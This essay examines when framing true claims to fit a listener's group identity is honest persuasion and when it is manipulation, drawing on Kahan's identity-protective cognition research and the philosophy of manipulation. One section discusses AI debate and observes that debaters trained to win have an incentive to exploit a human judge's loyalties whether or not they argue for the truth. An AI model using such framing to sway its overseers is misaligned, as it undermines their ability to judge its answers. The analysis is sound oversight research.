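# When identity-affirming framing of true claims is legitimate persuasion and when it is manipulation

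## What identity-affirming framing is and why it is disputed

Identity-affirming framing means presenting a claim so that accepting it is compatible with the listener's values or group membership, or even honours them. For instance, someone who wants an admirer of free markets to consider the evidence on climate change may mention that nuclear power is one possible response. The idea comes from research on science communication, where scholars had noticed that more information often failed to settle public disagreements about facts. It interests philosophers because it lies close to the line between persuasion and manipulation. The hard cases are those in which the claim is true, the speaker believes it and the framing contains no lie. The dispute is over whether a speaker may choose words to suit the listener's loyalties when those loyalties have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

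### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed much of the theory behind the technique. He uses the term identity-protective cognition for people's tendency to credit or dismiss evidence depending on whether accepting it would threaten their standing in a group they value. This is one form of motivated reasoning, in which people assess information to serve some goal other than accuracy, usually without noticing. In *Fixing the Communications Failure* (2010), Kahan introduces the idea with an experiment from the 1950s. Researchers showed students from two Ivy League colleges a film of a football game between their schools, in which the officials made a series of controversial calls against one team. Students from that team's college reported half as many illegal plays as students from the other college.

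Kahan thinks people treat evidence about risk much the same way. People with individualistic values admire commerce and industry. They tend to dismiss evidence of environmental danger because both would be restricted if everyone accepted it. People with egalitarian values see industry as a source of unjust inequality and readily believe the same evidence. Either group may reach a true belief or a false one, depending on the issue.

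*Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, by Kahan, argues that it is reasonable for an individual to attend to information in whatever way keeps her beliefs close to those of her peers. What one person does as a consumer, a voter or a participant in public argument is too small to affect the climate or climate policy, so being wrong about global warming puts neither her nor anyone she cares about in greater danger. But her friends and neighbours treat a position on climate change as a sign of whose side a person is on, and she could lose their trust if her belief doesn't fit with theirs. Although no single citizen has a reason to stop reasoning this way, the result when everyone does it is, in Kahan's words, "collectively disastrous", because citizens fail to converge on evidence that they need for their own protection.

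If that is correct, people who reason well should be better at protecting their identities, and more polarized. Kahan (2013) examined this in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* by giving 1,750 American adults a short test of their disposition to think effortfully instead of trusting intuition. Liberals and conservatives scored about equally, and the highest scorers were the most likely to show ideologically motivated reasoning. A 2014 survey showed the same pattern. Among people well above average in science comprehension, Kahan estimated that liberal Democrats had a 90% chance of answering that the earth is warming mostly because of human activity, while conservative Republicans had a 13% chance.

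Such gaps can exist even when both sides know what scientists think. Kahan also looked at a standard survey question on whether humans developed from earlier species of animals, which religious Americans answer "wrongly" far more often than others with the same grasp of science. When the question opened with the words "according to the theory of evolution", the difference disappeared. Respondents could then report what they knew without denying their religious identity. Identity-affirming framing is meant to ease the same conflict when people are deciding what to believe themselves, not just reporting what scientists believe.

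The account has weak points. Wanting to keep one's friends seems to be a reason to profess a belief, not to hold it. Marshall answers in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that constant pretence is a strain, which gives people a further reason to believe what they profess. He still suspects that Kahan exaggerates in calling the behaviour perfectly rational. He also cites a recent large replication in which social identity had a robust effect on how people evaluated evidence, but the effect was no stronger among the more numerate. The evidence is therefore stronger for the basic tendency than for the claim that skilled reasoners show more of it. The tendency is also hard to detect in any one person, because someone who doubts a study out of loyalty and someone who doubts it because of good earlier information may respond to it identically.

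### Kinds of framing

A frame here is the set of words, images and emphases that a speaker uses to convey something. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes this from a frame in thought, which is what a person considers relevant to a situation. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's frame in thought.

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. In the best-known experiment, which Druckman recounts, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. One group read that under the certain programme "200 people will be saved", and 72% chose it. A second group read that "400 people will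 die", and 78% chose the gamble.

Emphasis framing draws attention to some true considerations about an issue and not others. A newspaper can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or as a matter of public safety, and readers' opinions may shift accordingly. The two descriptions are not equivalent, and a reader could reasonably think one consideration outweighs the other. Most research on political framing concerns this kind. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) cites a review by Brugman and a colleague in which about nine in ten of the frames tested in experiments were emphasis frames.

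Moral reframing is arguing for a position the listener tends to oppose by appealing to moral values the listener already holds. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, give the example of same-sex marriage. An advocate might argue to conservatives that gay Americans are proud and patriotic, but talk to liberals about equal rights. The value serves as a premise, so a listener who cares about patriotism is given a reason, good or bad, to support the policy.

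Identity-affirming framing can work without any such premise. The *Second National Risk & Culture Study*, from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that includes Kahan, describes an experiment in which people read the same information about climate change alongside different solutions. People with individualistic and hierarchical outlooks became less willing to credit the information that warming exists, that humans cause it and that it is dangerous when the solution was stricter antipollution measures, and more willing when it was more nuclear power. (Kahan and his colleagues later ran a similar experiment with geoengineering in place of nuclear power.) Mentioning nuclear power changes what the listener stands to lose by accepting the conclusion, but it adds no evidence for the conclusion. Much of the disagreement over the technique starts from that fact.

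Kahan defends such techniques on the grounds that they are meant to let people consider the best available evidence with an open mind, not to win acceptance of any particular conclusion. But they can also be used in other ways. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, observes that people also accept misinformation more readily, and resist its correction, when it affirms their identity.

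Recent evidence suggests that there is little reason for either high hopes or great fears about these methods. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them moved several attitudes by between one and four percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, which gives little reason to expect large gains from tailoring. FORRT's replication database lists a failed attempt to reproduce one of the better-known results, on patriotic appeals for conservation, in its entry for *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. Small effects make it less plausible that a well-chosen frame can win over a whole public, but they do not settle the ethical question, because a speaker can wrong a listener with a message that barely works.

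### AI debate and the judge who cannot check

The question also arises for AI, because some researchers propose to supervise advanced systems by having them argue. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems take turns defending opposing answers to a question, and a judge, often a less capable human, decides between them. The judge need not be able to answer the question alone, because each debater has a strong incentive to point out the other's false steps, and following a single step is easier than working out the whole answer. The original motivation was partly mathematical. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts that a judge who can solve only the problems in P, roughly those a computer can solve quickly, could in principle certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is far larger, provided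 that the debate may run for enough rounds. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the consultant's answer was right half the time.

Unlike the judge in the mathematical argument, a human judge can lose friends over a conclusion. A human judge who cannot check the answer also has to rely on other things, such as whether the conclusion sounds plausible and whether the speaker seems trustworthy, and identity affects both. In his work on vaccination, Kahan found that laypeople tend to see experts as credible when those experts seem to share their values. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists human biases among the main reasons to doubt that the truthful side of a debate will win. *When Honesty is Not Enough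 in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, so a debate may establish the right proposition and still leave the judge with an interpretation that a debater chose for strategic reasons. Debate made human judges more accurate in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), but afterwards the judges were still wrong about 30% of the time in the first and 42% in the second.

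A system trained to win debates has an incentive to use whatever framing suits its judge, and both honest and dishonest debaters can do this. If the judge's loyalties conflict with the truth, an honest debater may lose by ignoring them. If it affirms them instead, it may win partly through a method that would have worked just as well for a liar.

### Five messages

Suppose a judge must decide whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming, which it is. She values free enterprise, distrusts regulation and cannot assess the climate science herself. A human or AI speaker is arguing for the true answer and can send her one of five messages.

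| Message | What the speaker tells the judge |
|---|---|
| Plain | The evidence only. It includes a count of research abstracts: of those that took a position on human-caused warming, 97.1% endorsed it. |
| Affirming | The same evidence, with the true remark that nuclear power and private innovation are among the possible responses, alongside limits on emissions. |
| Reworded | The same evidence, with the figure turned round: of those abstracts, 2.9% did not endorse human-caused warming. |
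| Group-cue | The same evidence, with the remark "people who value enterprise, like you, see this". |
| Selective | The affirming message without the words about limits on emissions, which the speaker knows she would think relevant. |

The plain message is less neutral than it looks. The figure comes from a 2013 review of about 12,000 articles by John Cook and colleagues, and Kahan says campaigners used a rounded version of it in videos that mocked Republican politicians as climate change deniers. Republicans may therefore hear "97%" as an insult. The reworded message gives the same proportion without the slogan. Rewording a claim can thus make it easier or harder for a particular group to accept, even when the new wording adds no facts.

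The group-cue message tells listeners that people like them accept the claim. The Cultural Cognition Project calls this identity vouching and distinguishes it from affirmation. In identity vouching, the reassurance comes from a communicator who shares the listener's outlook. In the vaccination experiment, Kahan and his colleagues attributed arguments for and against mandatory HPV vaccination to fictional experts whose looks and publications suggested different values. Polarization disappeared when the argument on each side came from the expert whom listeners least expected to make it. The group-cue message in the table is true of some people who value enterprise, but it may suggest that the view is common among them. Only 22% of the right-leaning respondents in Kahan's 2014 survey named human activity as the main source of warming.

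The affirming and selective messages differ by a few words. Both contain something true that the judge will be glad to hear, but only the affirming one adds that accepting the evidence may still bring the regulation she dislikes.

People who accept every fact in these messages still disagree about which of them a speaker may send. Some think that fitting a true claim to the listener's values is good communication, because it removes an obstacle unrelated to the claim's truth and leaves the listener freer to weigh the evidence. Others think it is manipulation, because it influences the listener through attachment to a group rather than through reasons to think the claim is true. Still others think the same words can be honest persuasion from one speaker and manipulation from another, depending on why the speaker chose them and what the speaker is trying to achieve.

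## The case that fitting true content to a listener's values is good communication

Anyone who argues for a claim has to begin from something the listener already accepts, and defenders of identity-affirming framing see it as an extension of this. They can also point to a practice that the political philosopher John Rawls permitted, the difficulty of presenting anything neutrally, and the harm that a needless threat does to a listener's judgement. Each argument works better for some of the five messages than for others.

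### Arguing from the listener's premises

Aristotle gives the classic defence in his *Rhetoric* (fourth century BC). He observed that even a speaker with exact knowledge will fail to convince some audiences, because some people cannot be instructed. With them a speaker must use "notions possessed by everybody". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that orators look for assumptions their audience already accepts, because they want to persuade people "on the basis of their own convictions". Their main tool is the enthymeme, a short argument that often leaves the listener to supply a familiar premise. For example, to show that Dorieus won a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, since everyone knows the prize is a crown.

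Aristotle also thought that speakers have a duty to do this well. He argued that true and just things naturally tend to prevail, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly and deserve the blame. On this view, a scientist who loses an audience because she ignored its beliefs has failed at part of her job.

Later writers call an argument *ex concessis* when it draws a conclusion from what the other party has conceded, whether or not the arguer agrees. For example, an atheist who objects to trophy hunting might tell a devout hunter that his own belief in caring for God's creation counts against it. The hunter can inspect this argument and reject the inference, or decide that he never believed the premise. The argument's weakness is that it shows only that some of his beliefs conflict, not which of them is false.

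The judge in the climate example may resist the evidence because she assumes that accepting it means accepting heavy regulation as the only response. The remark about nuclear power and private innovation shows her, in terms she already accepts, that this assumption is wrong. Aristotle's defence covers the affirming message to that extent. The message is not an *ex concessis* argument that humans are warming the planet, since her belief in free enterprise implies nothing about the atmosphere. The defence covers moral reframing more directly, because there the listener's value is a premise for the conclusion.

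Aristotle offers less reliable support for remarks that merely please, since both sides can cite him on whether a speaker may put the judge at ease. He wrote that "it is not right to pervert the judge" by moving him to anger, envy or pity, and compared doing so to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He added that people who judge other people's affairs tend to listen with partiality, so winning them over helps the speaker, and he approved of courts that forbid irrelevant speaking. Yet in the next chapter he lists putting the audience into a certain frame of mind among the proper means of persuasion, because people judge differently when pleased and friendly than when pained and hostile.

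### Reasoning from conjecture

Rawls wanted citizens to justify important laws with public reasons, which draw on political ideas that people of different faiths can share, such as freedom and equality. Some citizens think their religion conflicts with those ideas. Rawls allowed others to reason with them from conjecture, which means arguing from premises the listener holds and the speaker may not share. The aim is to show these citizens that their own doctrine lets them accept liberal political principles.

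*The limits of conjecture* (Badano and Nuti, 2019) describes a detailed example, Andrew March's work on Islam. March, who is not a Muslim, considers interpretations of the Qur'an on which Muslims must emigrate from any non-Muslim country and may not recognise its government as legitimate. He compares these with other ideas from the same tradition, including *aman*, a contractual obligation of loyalty to a state that protects its Muslim residents. He concludes that the most plausible interpretation of the tradition is consistent with Muslims and non-Muslims cooperating as equal citizens.

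The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman defends the practice at length in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012). He starts from the objection that public reasons may favour a law that someone's religion condemns, and that Rawls's theory seems to offer no way to decide which should win. More public reasons will not help with a citizen who doubts that public reasons should have priority. A speaker can instead use conjecture, arguing from within the citizen's own religion that she has grounds to give them priority. Schwartzman thinks this can work with at least some such citizens. According to Badano and Nuti, he is responding to critics who stress the personal burden on religious people of letting shared political reasons govern. When conjecture succeeds, it eases that burden, much as the remark about nuclear power makes climate science easier to accept.

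An obvious objection is that conjecture is insincere, because the speaker argues from premises she does not believe. The usual answer is that she should disclose this. Rawls required speakers to explain their intentions openly and to say that they do not assert the premises. A listener who knows this is not misled about what the speaker thinks. The requirement fits Schwartzman's wider argument that insincere officials disrespect the people they govern and corrupt public deliberation.

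Another worry is cultural imperialism, since an outsider who tells believers what their religion implies may seem to impose foreign values on them. Stevens and Clayton reply in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable* that conjecture does not challenge the listener's fundamental beliefs. The speaker accepts those beliefs for the sake of argument and tries to clear up a misunderstanding about what follows from them, though the misunderstanding may turn out to be the speaker's.

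Believers may also deny that an outsider has any authority to interpret their doctrine. Schwartzman replies that the speaker, whom he expects to have considerable expertise, can present her scholarly credentials. Some believers will insist that nobody raised outside the faith could learn enough. She can answer that a view outsiders cannot learn about is a poor basis for political power over them. Stevens and Clayton note that many of her listeners will be unmoved by this. Schwartzman himself recognises that many religious communities leave ethical and political questions to particular authorities, such as imams.

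Clayton and Stevens had earlier posed a dilemma for politicians and philosophers who argue in this way. They imagined a citizen, Ian, who wants the law to enforce his religious convictions because he believes God commands it. Donald also believes in divine commands, but thinks they include freedom of faith. Richard rejects the idea of divine commands and supports liberal democracy on other grounds. A politician alienates Donald if she tells Ian that there are no divine commands, and alienates Richard if she tells Ian that he has misunderstood them. She could say only that *if* there are divine commands, they support liberal principles, but that looks disingenuous because her purpose is to persuade Ian of conclusions she already held. Clayton and Stevens concluded that reasonable members of Ian's own faith should talk to him instead.

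Wong (2019), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, thinks the politician can avoid the problem. A conditional argument neither affirms nor denies the doctrine, so Donald and Richard have nothing to object to. Hiding a prior view is disingenuous, but having one is not, since most people in a public discussion do. Rawls said that conjecture should be "sincere and not manipulative", and Wong takes this to mean that speakers must disclose their beliefs and aims and be willing to change their minds, even about liberalism. His example is a speech that Bernie Sanders, a secular Jewish senator, gave in 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian school. Sanders quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and admitted that he was no theologian. Some students warmed to him, though Wong concedes that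 a short speech could hardly persuade most of them.

In their reply, Stevens and Clayton accept that conjecture can be sincere in Wong's sense, but they doubt that it will look sincere. Listeners may suspect bias, or find it arrogant when a politician explains a faith he does not practise. Disclosure can make matters worse, because a speaker who first explains why she thinks a belief is false may seem to care even less about what it implies. Badano and Nuti are more pessimistic, since each additional step from doctrine to politics gives people another chance to disagree. These are doubts about whether conjecture works, and Stevens and Clayton say explicitly that they object on pragmatic grounds, not on principle. But honesty and effectiveness do seem to conflict here, since Wong himself admits that a speaker who acknowledges being an outsider may be less persuasive.

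Rawls would therefore permit the affirming message only if the speaker added that she mentions nuclear power because she expects the judge to care about free enterprise, and that she may not care about it herself. That addition would be enough for Rawls, though the message might still fail Keith Dowding's common-reason condition, which asks persuaders to offer reasons that also move them. Rawls's permission does not cover the selective message, because conjecture is supposed to clear up a misunderstanding and a speaker who leaves out the limits on emissions creates one.

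### Whether any presentation is neutral

Gormley's *Deliberation, unjust exclusion, and the rhetorical turn* discusses the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that "rhetoric is an aspect of all discourse". If Young is right, a speaker who worries that her choice of words will influence the judge cannot avoid rhetoric by sticking to the plain message. Young also warned against building a theory of democracy on an ideal of speech that is "coolly and purely argumentative", partly out of concern for fairness. Norms of deliberation belong to particular cultures, and a discussion that favours one group's norms may admit everyone while denying some of them an effective voice.

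Defenders of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better, make a similar point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a surgeon who can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Since any framing will influence the patient, the argument goes, she does not manipulate him by choosing the one she thinks will lead to the better decision. The reworded message seems similar. The speaker had to state the proportion in some form, and she avoided the one that the judge might hear as an insult.

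The encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of this to push a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the push. Similarly, using non-rational influence on purpose is not justified merely because people always undergo some of it unintentionally.

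This defeats the argument in its simplest form, which would excuse far too much. Every message leaves something out, so the speaker who sends the selective message could also say that omission is unavoidable. But Jones could have let the crowd jostle him without aiming at anybody, whereas the surgeon knows how both wordings affect patients and can't avoid choosing between them knowingly. A better comparison might be a passenger who sees that the next lurch will throw him against either a frail man or a sturdy one, and leans towards the sturdy one. He does nothing wrong, although he bumps someone deliberately. So choosing words with their effects in mind cannot be wrong in itself, but it can be wrong to choose them for certain effects, or when a less slanted option is available. The speaker of the reworded message had a less slanted option, which was to give both figures. The argument also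 does little to justify the affirming message, because nobody had to mention nuclear power.

Some theorists go further and judge rhetoric by its results. The deliberative democracy theorist John Dryzek came to think that even ugly rhetoric is welcome if it improves public deliberation as a whole. He cited the Australian politician Pauline Hanson, who was willing to use racial stereotypes but whose career, he argued, made the country more deliberative by bringing neglected points of view into the open. Gormley objects that the targets of such rhetoric have little reason to accept their suffering for the sake of the system. A judge misled for the sake of better climate policy could make the same complaint.

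In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges engage reasoning, though much of this dispute assumes they bypass it. On his account, they present reasons to psychological mechanisms that exist to respond to such reasons, even when the person does not consciously deliberate. For instance, if an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out, the staff may sensibly take this as advice. Such a nudge is more like telling someone something than shoving her, so the subway story does not apply to it.

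Levy's argument justifies a message only if its framing gives the listener a relevant reason. It is unclear whether the reworded message does this, because a judge might infer from the choice of figure that the speaker considers the dissenting papers important. The affirming message does give the judge a reason, but that reason concerns what the judge would lose by accepting the science, not whether the science is true.

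### Removing a needless threat

Defenders can grant that last point and still say that affirmation helps the judge to reason. If identity-protective cognition leads her to discount good evidence, a speaker who removes the threat to her identity gives her a chance to weigh that evidence properly, while one who ignores the problem leaves her reasoning badly. In terms of Aristotle's comparison, the speaker is trying to straighten a carpenter's rule that was already warped.

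The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive illiberalism & expressive overdetermination … a fragment* applies this thought to legislation. It proposes a norm of "expressive overdetermination", under which political actors would cooperate on policies in which people with opposing worldviews can each see their own values affirmed. Such policies would remove the threats to status that make people resist accurate information, so citizens would be more likely to agree on the facts and to get them right. Each side has to make room for the other's values, and the policy itself, not just its wording, has to contain something for both. By that standard, a speaker may reassure the judge with nuclear power only if it is a real option.

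Badano and Nuti describe the work of Jahan Mahmood, a military historian in Birmingham who runs workshops for British Muslims on what Muslims have contributed to British military campaigns. Punjabi Muslims, for instance, formed the largest component of the British army outside the UK in both world wars. Right-wing populists and Islamists both portray Muslim identity as irreconcilable with loyalty to Britain, and this history is evidence that they are wrong. The facts Mahmood presents make the supposed conflict between his listeners' loyalties look much less real, and he does not need to interpret the Qur'an or argue from any religious premise.

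The argument depends largely on whether a threat is needless. Some threats come from the presentation, like the insult that some Republicans may hear in "97%", and others from a mistaken belief about what a claim implies. But some come from the facts. Climate science gives a supporter of free enterprise reason to expect regulation she will dislike, and a speaker who conceals this adds a new distortion. The argument therefore supports the reworded and affirming messages but not the selective one. It also relies on the empirical assumption that affirmed listeners weigh evidence better and do not just agree more. If affirmation made listeners as ready to accept weak evidence as strong, the speaker would only have replaced a bias against the claim with a bias toward it.

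None of these arguments plainly covers the group-cue message. A speaker who says "People who value enterprise, like you, see this" draws no conclusion from the judge's values, discloses nothing about their own intentions, and could easily have left the remark out. The best defence of the message is that it removes a threat by assuring the judge that she will have company if she accepts the science. But most people on her side of politics reject the claim, so the assurance may be false. The message also uses her loyalty to push her towards the evidence, whereas the affirming message is meant to stop that loyalty from pushing her away from it.

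Clayton and Stevens's preference for persuaders who share the listener's faith offers little help here. It also relies on group membership, but membership mainly earns those persuaders a hearing, and they must still offer an interpretation of the faith that the listener can examine. Groups can also have authority over some questions. A Catholic has a reason to defer to the Pope about Catholic doctrine, but people who value enterprise have no special authority about the climate.

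## The case that it manipulates by working around the listener's reason

A critic of affirming framing can accept that the judge in the climate example ends up with a true belief and that the speaker wished her well. The critic objects that she was supposed to be weighing evidence about the atmosphere, and the speaker moved her by changing how she felt about the politics of climate change. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, classes manipulation with lying and paternalistic coercion because all three deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. That insult can remain even when the person benefits. Whether affirming framing is manipulation in this sense depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

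### Going around deliberation

The case often starts from the bypass-or-subvert view, on which manipulation must go around the target's rational capacities or impair them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates bypassing with an imaginary subliminal advertisement that is as effective as people feared such advertisements would be. The words "Drink Coke" influence what viewers do without the viewers considering whether they want one. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning are other common examples.

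By that standard, none of the five messages is manipulative, because the judge reads each one consciously and then makes up her mind. But the standard seems too narrow, because almost nothing else would count as manipulation either, not even guilt trips. The encyclopedia lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement, and none of them shuts out deliberation as completely as the imaginary advertisement does.

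Eric Cave offers a slightly wider test, which covers influence that works by engaging motives the target is unaware of. Critics of affirmation could appeal to this test, since people usually don't notice that they are protecting their identities, but it might count the plain message as manipulative instead of the affirming one. The plain message, with its "97%", is more likely to trigger the motive to protect one's identity, which the affirming message is meant to reduce.

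A much looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation as manipulation, but it covers things that few people would call manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and the affirming message seems to do something like this, because the remark about nuclear power may sway the judge without being evidence. The definition would also cover dressing well for a job interview, since candidates wear a good suit to make an impression even though it tells an employer very little about what they are like on other days. Similarly, a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may teach smokers nothing new, and someone who asks "How would you feel if they did that to you?" often appeals more to feeling than to fact.

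One could say instead that emotions are part of reason when they suit the situation. Fear suits smoking, so the gruesome picture is acceptable. But then we need to know which feelings suit which situations, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to settle such questions. The judge may feel relieved to hear that private enterprise has a place in climate policy. Her relief suits that news, but it isn't evidence about whether the planet is warming, and we can't tell from the idea of bypassing which of those facts matters more.

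The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will separate manipulation from everything else. In a 2025 book, he argues that influence is manipulative to the degree that it resembles operating a person like a mechanism. His examples include calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes better, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. The affirming message could then be manipulative without anyone having much reason to object to it. The encyclopedia's objection is that people usually call something manipulation partly to criticise it, and an account this broad loses that criticism. Cohen is still debating the question with Robert Noggle, who thinks that manipulation can be defined, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue of four articles by the two of them for September 2026.

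### Influence the listener does not notice

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum take a middle position. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. On this definition, a person can be manipulated even while she deliberates, as long as she doesn't see what is influencing her.

The reworded message fits this definition quite well. The judge sees "2.9%" with no sign that the speaker chose it to avoid "97%". The selective message fits too. The political theorist Alan Ware, who proposed an early version of the account in 1981, listed withholding information as one way a manipulator can shape someone's choice without her understanding it.

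Whether the affirming message counts as hidden influence depends on what has to be hidden. The judge can see the words about nuclear power, but she may not realise they are there to reassure her. Some theorists think a hidden purpose is enough. Gregory Whitfield says manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny those intentions later. A speaker who mentions nuclear power can always say she was just listing the options. But the judge could easily ask why nuclear power came up, and an honest speaker would tell her. If so, the influence is not one that she "couldn't easily become aware of".

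The group-cue message is harder for the account to explain, because the speaker openly tells the judge that people like her agree. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses social proof, a tactic that exploits the human tendency to follow the crowd. He thinks it was clearly manipulative in some settings, such as Jim Jones's People's Temple, although it does not seem deceptive. People also tend to know when someone is nagging or guilt-tripping them, and they give in anyway. An account probably identifies the wrong feature if it implies that a speaker does wrong by presenting a percentage the other way round but not by exploiting a listener's wish to belong.

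### Leading the listener into a mistake

Other philosophers think manipulation is a kind of trickery, and they look at the state in which the influence leaves its target. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it is inappropriate to the situation. Attention falls short when someone dwells too much on things that matter less to the decision. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons "disguised as good." Anne Barnhill gives a similar account but adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in their self-interest.

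These accounts handle the group-cue message well. It assures the judge, perhaps falsely, that others in her group agree, and presents this as a good reason to believe the claim. The selective message also fails, because what it omits misleads her. The plain message passes unless the speaker chose "97%" to provoke her.

The affirming message is harder to judge. The speaker has got her thinking about reactors, which are irrelevant to what is warming the planet, but she was probably already thinking about regulation, which is just as irrelevant. If the remark removes that worry and she turns to the evidence, her attention is closer to the ideal than before. But if she accepts the evidence because she likes the policy, the speaker has led her into a mistake, even though her new belief is true. The reworded message is similarly mixed. It may spare her some unjustified irritation, but it also directs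 her attention to the 2.9%, which hardly deserves it.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account explains more directly how someone can manipulate a listener into a true belief. Renzo argues that people usually go on reasoning while they are being manipulated, and that manipulators depend on this. Iago, for instance, can ruin Othello only because Othello draws conclusions from what he sees. Renzo holds that manipulating people means exploiting their capacity to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. They might fail to do what they have reason to do, or they might do it for the wrong reason. A judge who gives the correct verdict because it comforts her does it for the wrong reason, so a speaker who manipulates her into it cannot defend the message just by pointing out that its conclusion is true. Nor can the speaker defend it by saying that it was meant to help her. Renzo thinks that even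 manipulating people into achieving their own goals imposes an end on them, when they should be free to decide whether and how to pursue those goals.

But Renzo also requires the manipulator to intend that the target's reasoning fall short. A speaker who mentions nuclear power so that the judge will weigh the evidence more fairly intends the opposite. Renzo's account concerns reasons for action, so it applies more easily to the judge's verdict than to her private beliefs. And the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks which reasons count. If prudential reasons do, a judge who dismisses evidence to keep her friends is responding to reasons she really has, and anyone who tries to change her mind is interfering with that response.

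### Marshall's trilemma

Marshall, a philosopher at the University of Washington, builds an argument on that last possibility. He claims that every way of trying to change certain political beliefs, including persuasion by good arguments, is disrespectful unless something defeats the disrespect. He was partly inspired by George Tsai, who argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that one can fail to respect people's autonomy even while offering them reasons. If Marshall and Tsai are right, a speaker who avoids framing and sticks to the evidence may still wrong the listener.

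The argument rests on two psychological assumptions. One is that people maintain many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, unrelated to whether the beliefs are true. Marshall's main example is Kahan's work on group loyalty, but he also mentions theories on which people want to think well of themselves, save mental effort or (most controversially) manage their fear of death. The assumption is only about how people keep beliefs, since someone may form a belief on good evidence and then keep it by choosing what to pay attention to and whom to spend time with.

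The other assumption is that these beliefs are connected to what Marshall calls epistemic esteem, meaning that the person who holds them, or someone in her social circle, takes them as a sign that she is good at assessing evidence. One can often tell whether a belief has this connection by how much it would hurt her to hear that she doesn't know what she is talking about. Marshall, who studies Kant, would mind hearing this much more in a conversation about Kant than in one about baking.

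He is fairly cautious about both assumptions. The personal reasons may often be too weak to be the main thing sustaining a belief, and some apparent loyalty may be a less obvious way of responding to evidence. He knows of no study that directly measures how people react when others dismiss their political views, so he cites more indirect evidence, including a survey in which American liberals and conservatives tended to see each other as unintelligent more than immoral. If a belief lacks either feature, at least part of the argument fails.

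Marshall calls an act "prima facie" disrespectful if it has features that make it disrespectful unless something defeats them. What he calls undercutting defeaters remove some or all of the disrespect. If a listener knows exactly what she is agreeing to and invites a speaker to use every trick available, the tricks may not be disrespectful at all. Rebutting defeaters outweigh the disrespect but don't remove it. For example, telling a lie that prevents a disaster might be right, but the liar could still owe the listener an apology.

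Marshall thinks people owe it to each other to engage as fellow reasoners and not to interfere with each other's aims. To show how demanding the second duty is, he describes someone whose cousin plans to drive 200 miles to a white supremacist convention and invites them to try to stop him. The only peaceful way to stop him is to hide his keys. Marshall thinks this isn't obviously justified, even though the cousin invited the attempt and the trip might do harm. If it is justified, he thinks the cousin might still be owed an apology. He concludes that agreeing to talk about politics doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the persuader does next.

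A persuader who knows that someone holds a belief for personal reasons can ignore those reasons, discuss them openly, or take them into account without saying so. Marshall finds something disrespectful in each approach.

A speaker who ignores the listener's aims is insensitive, and a plain message risks this. If the judge's doubts about climate science help her keep her place among her friends, she has a permissible aim, and the speaker is interfering with it without considering it. Marshall doesn't think the speaker is excused by the fact that she might find other friends. It would be insensitive to throw out the cardamom that a cook was about to add to a soup, even if the soup could be just as tasty without it. Consent can help, as when a man sits at a booth with a sign inviting passers-by to change his mind about the moon landing. But a skilled persuader who kept dismantling his whole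 view of the world as he became distraught would still be insensitive. The disrespect may also be defeated if the listener's aim is itself immoral, if she directly wrongs others in pursuing it, or if she has treated the persuader with contempt and is therefore owed no respect.

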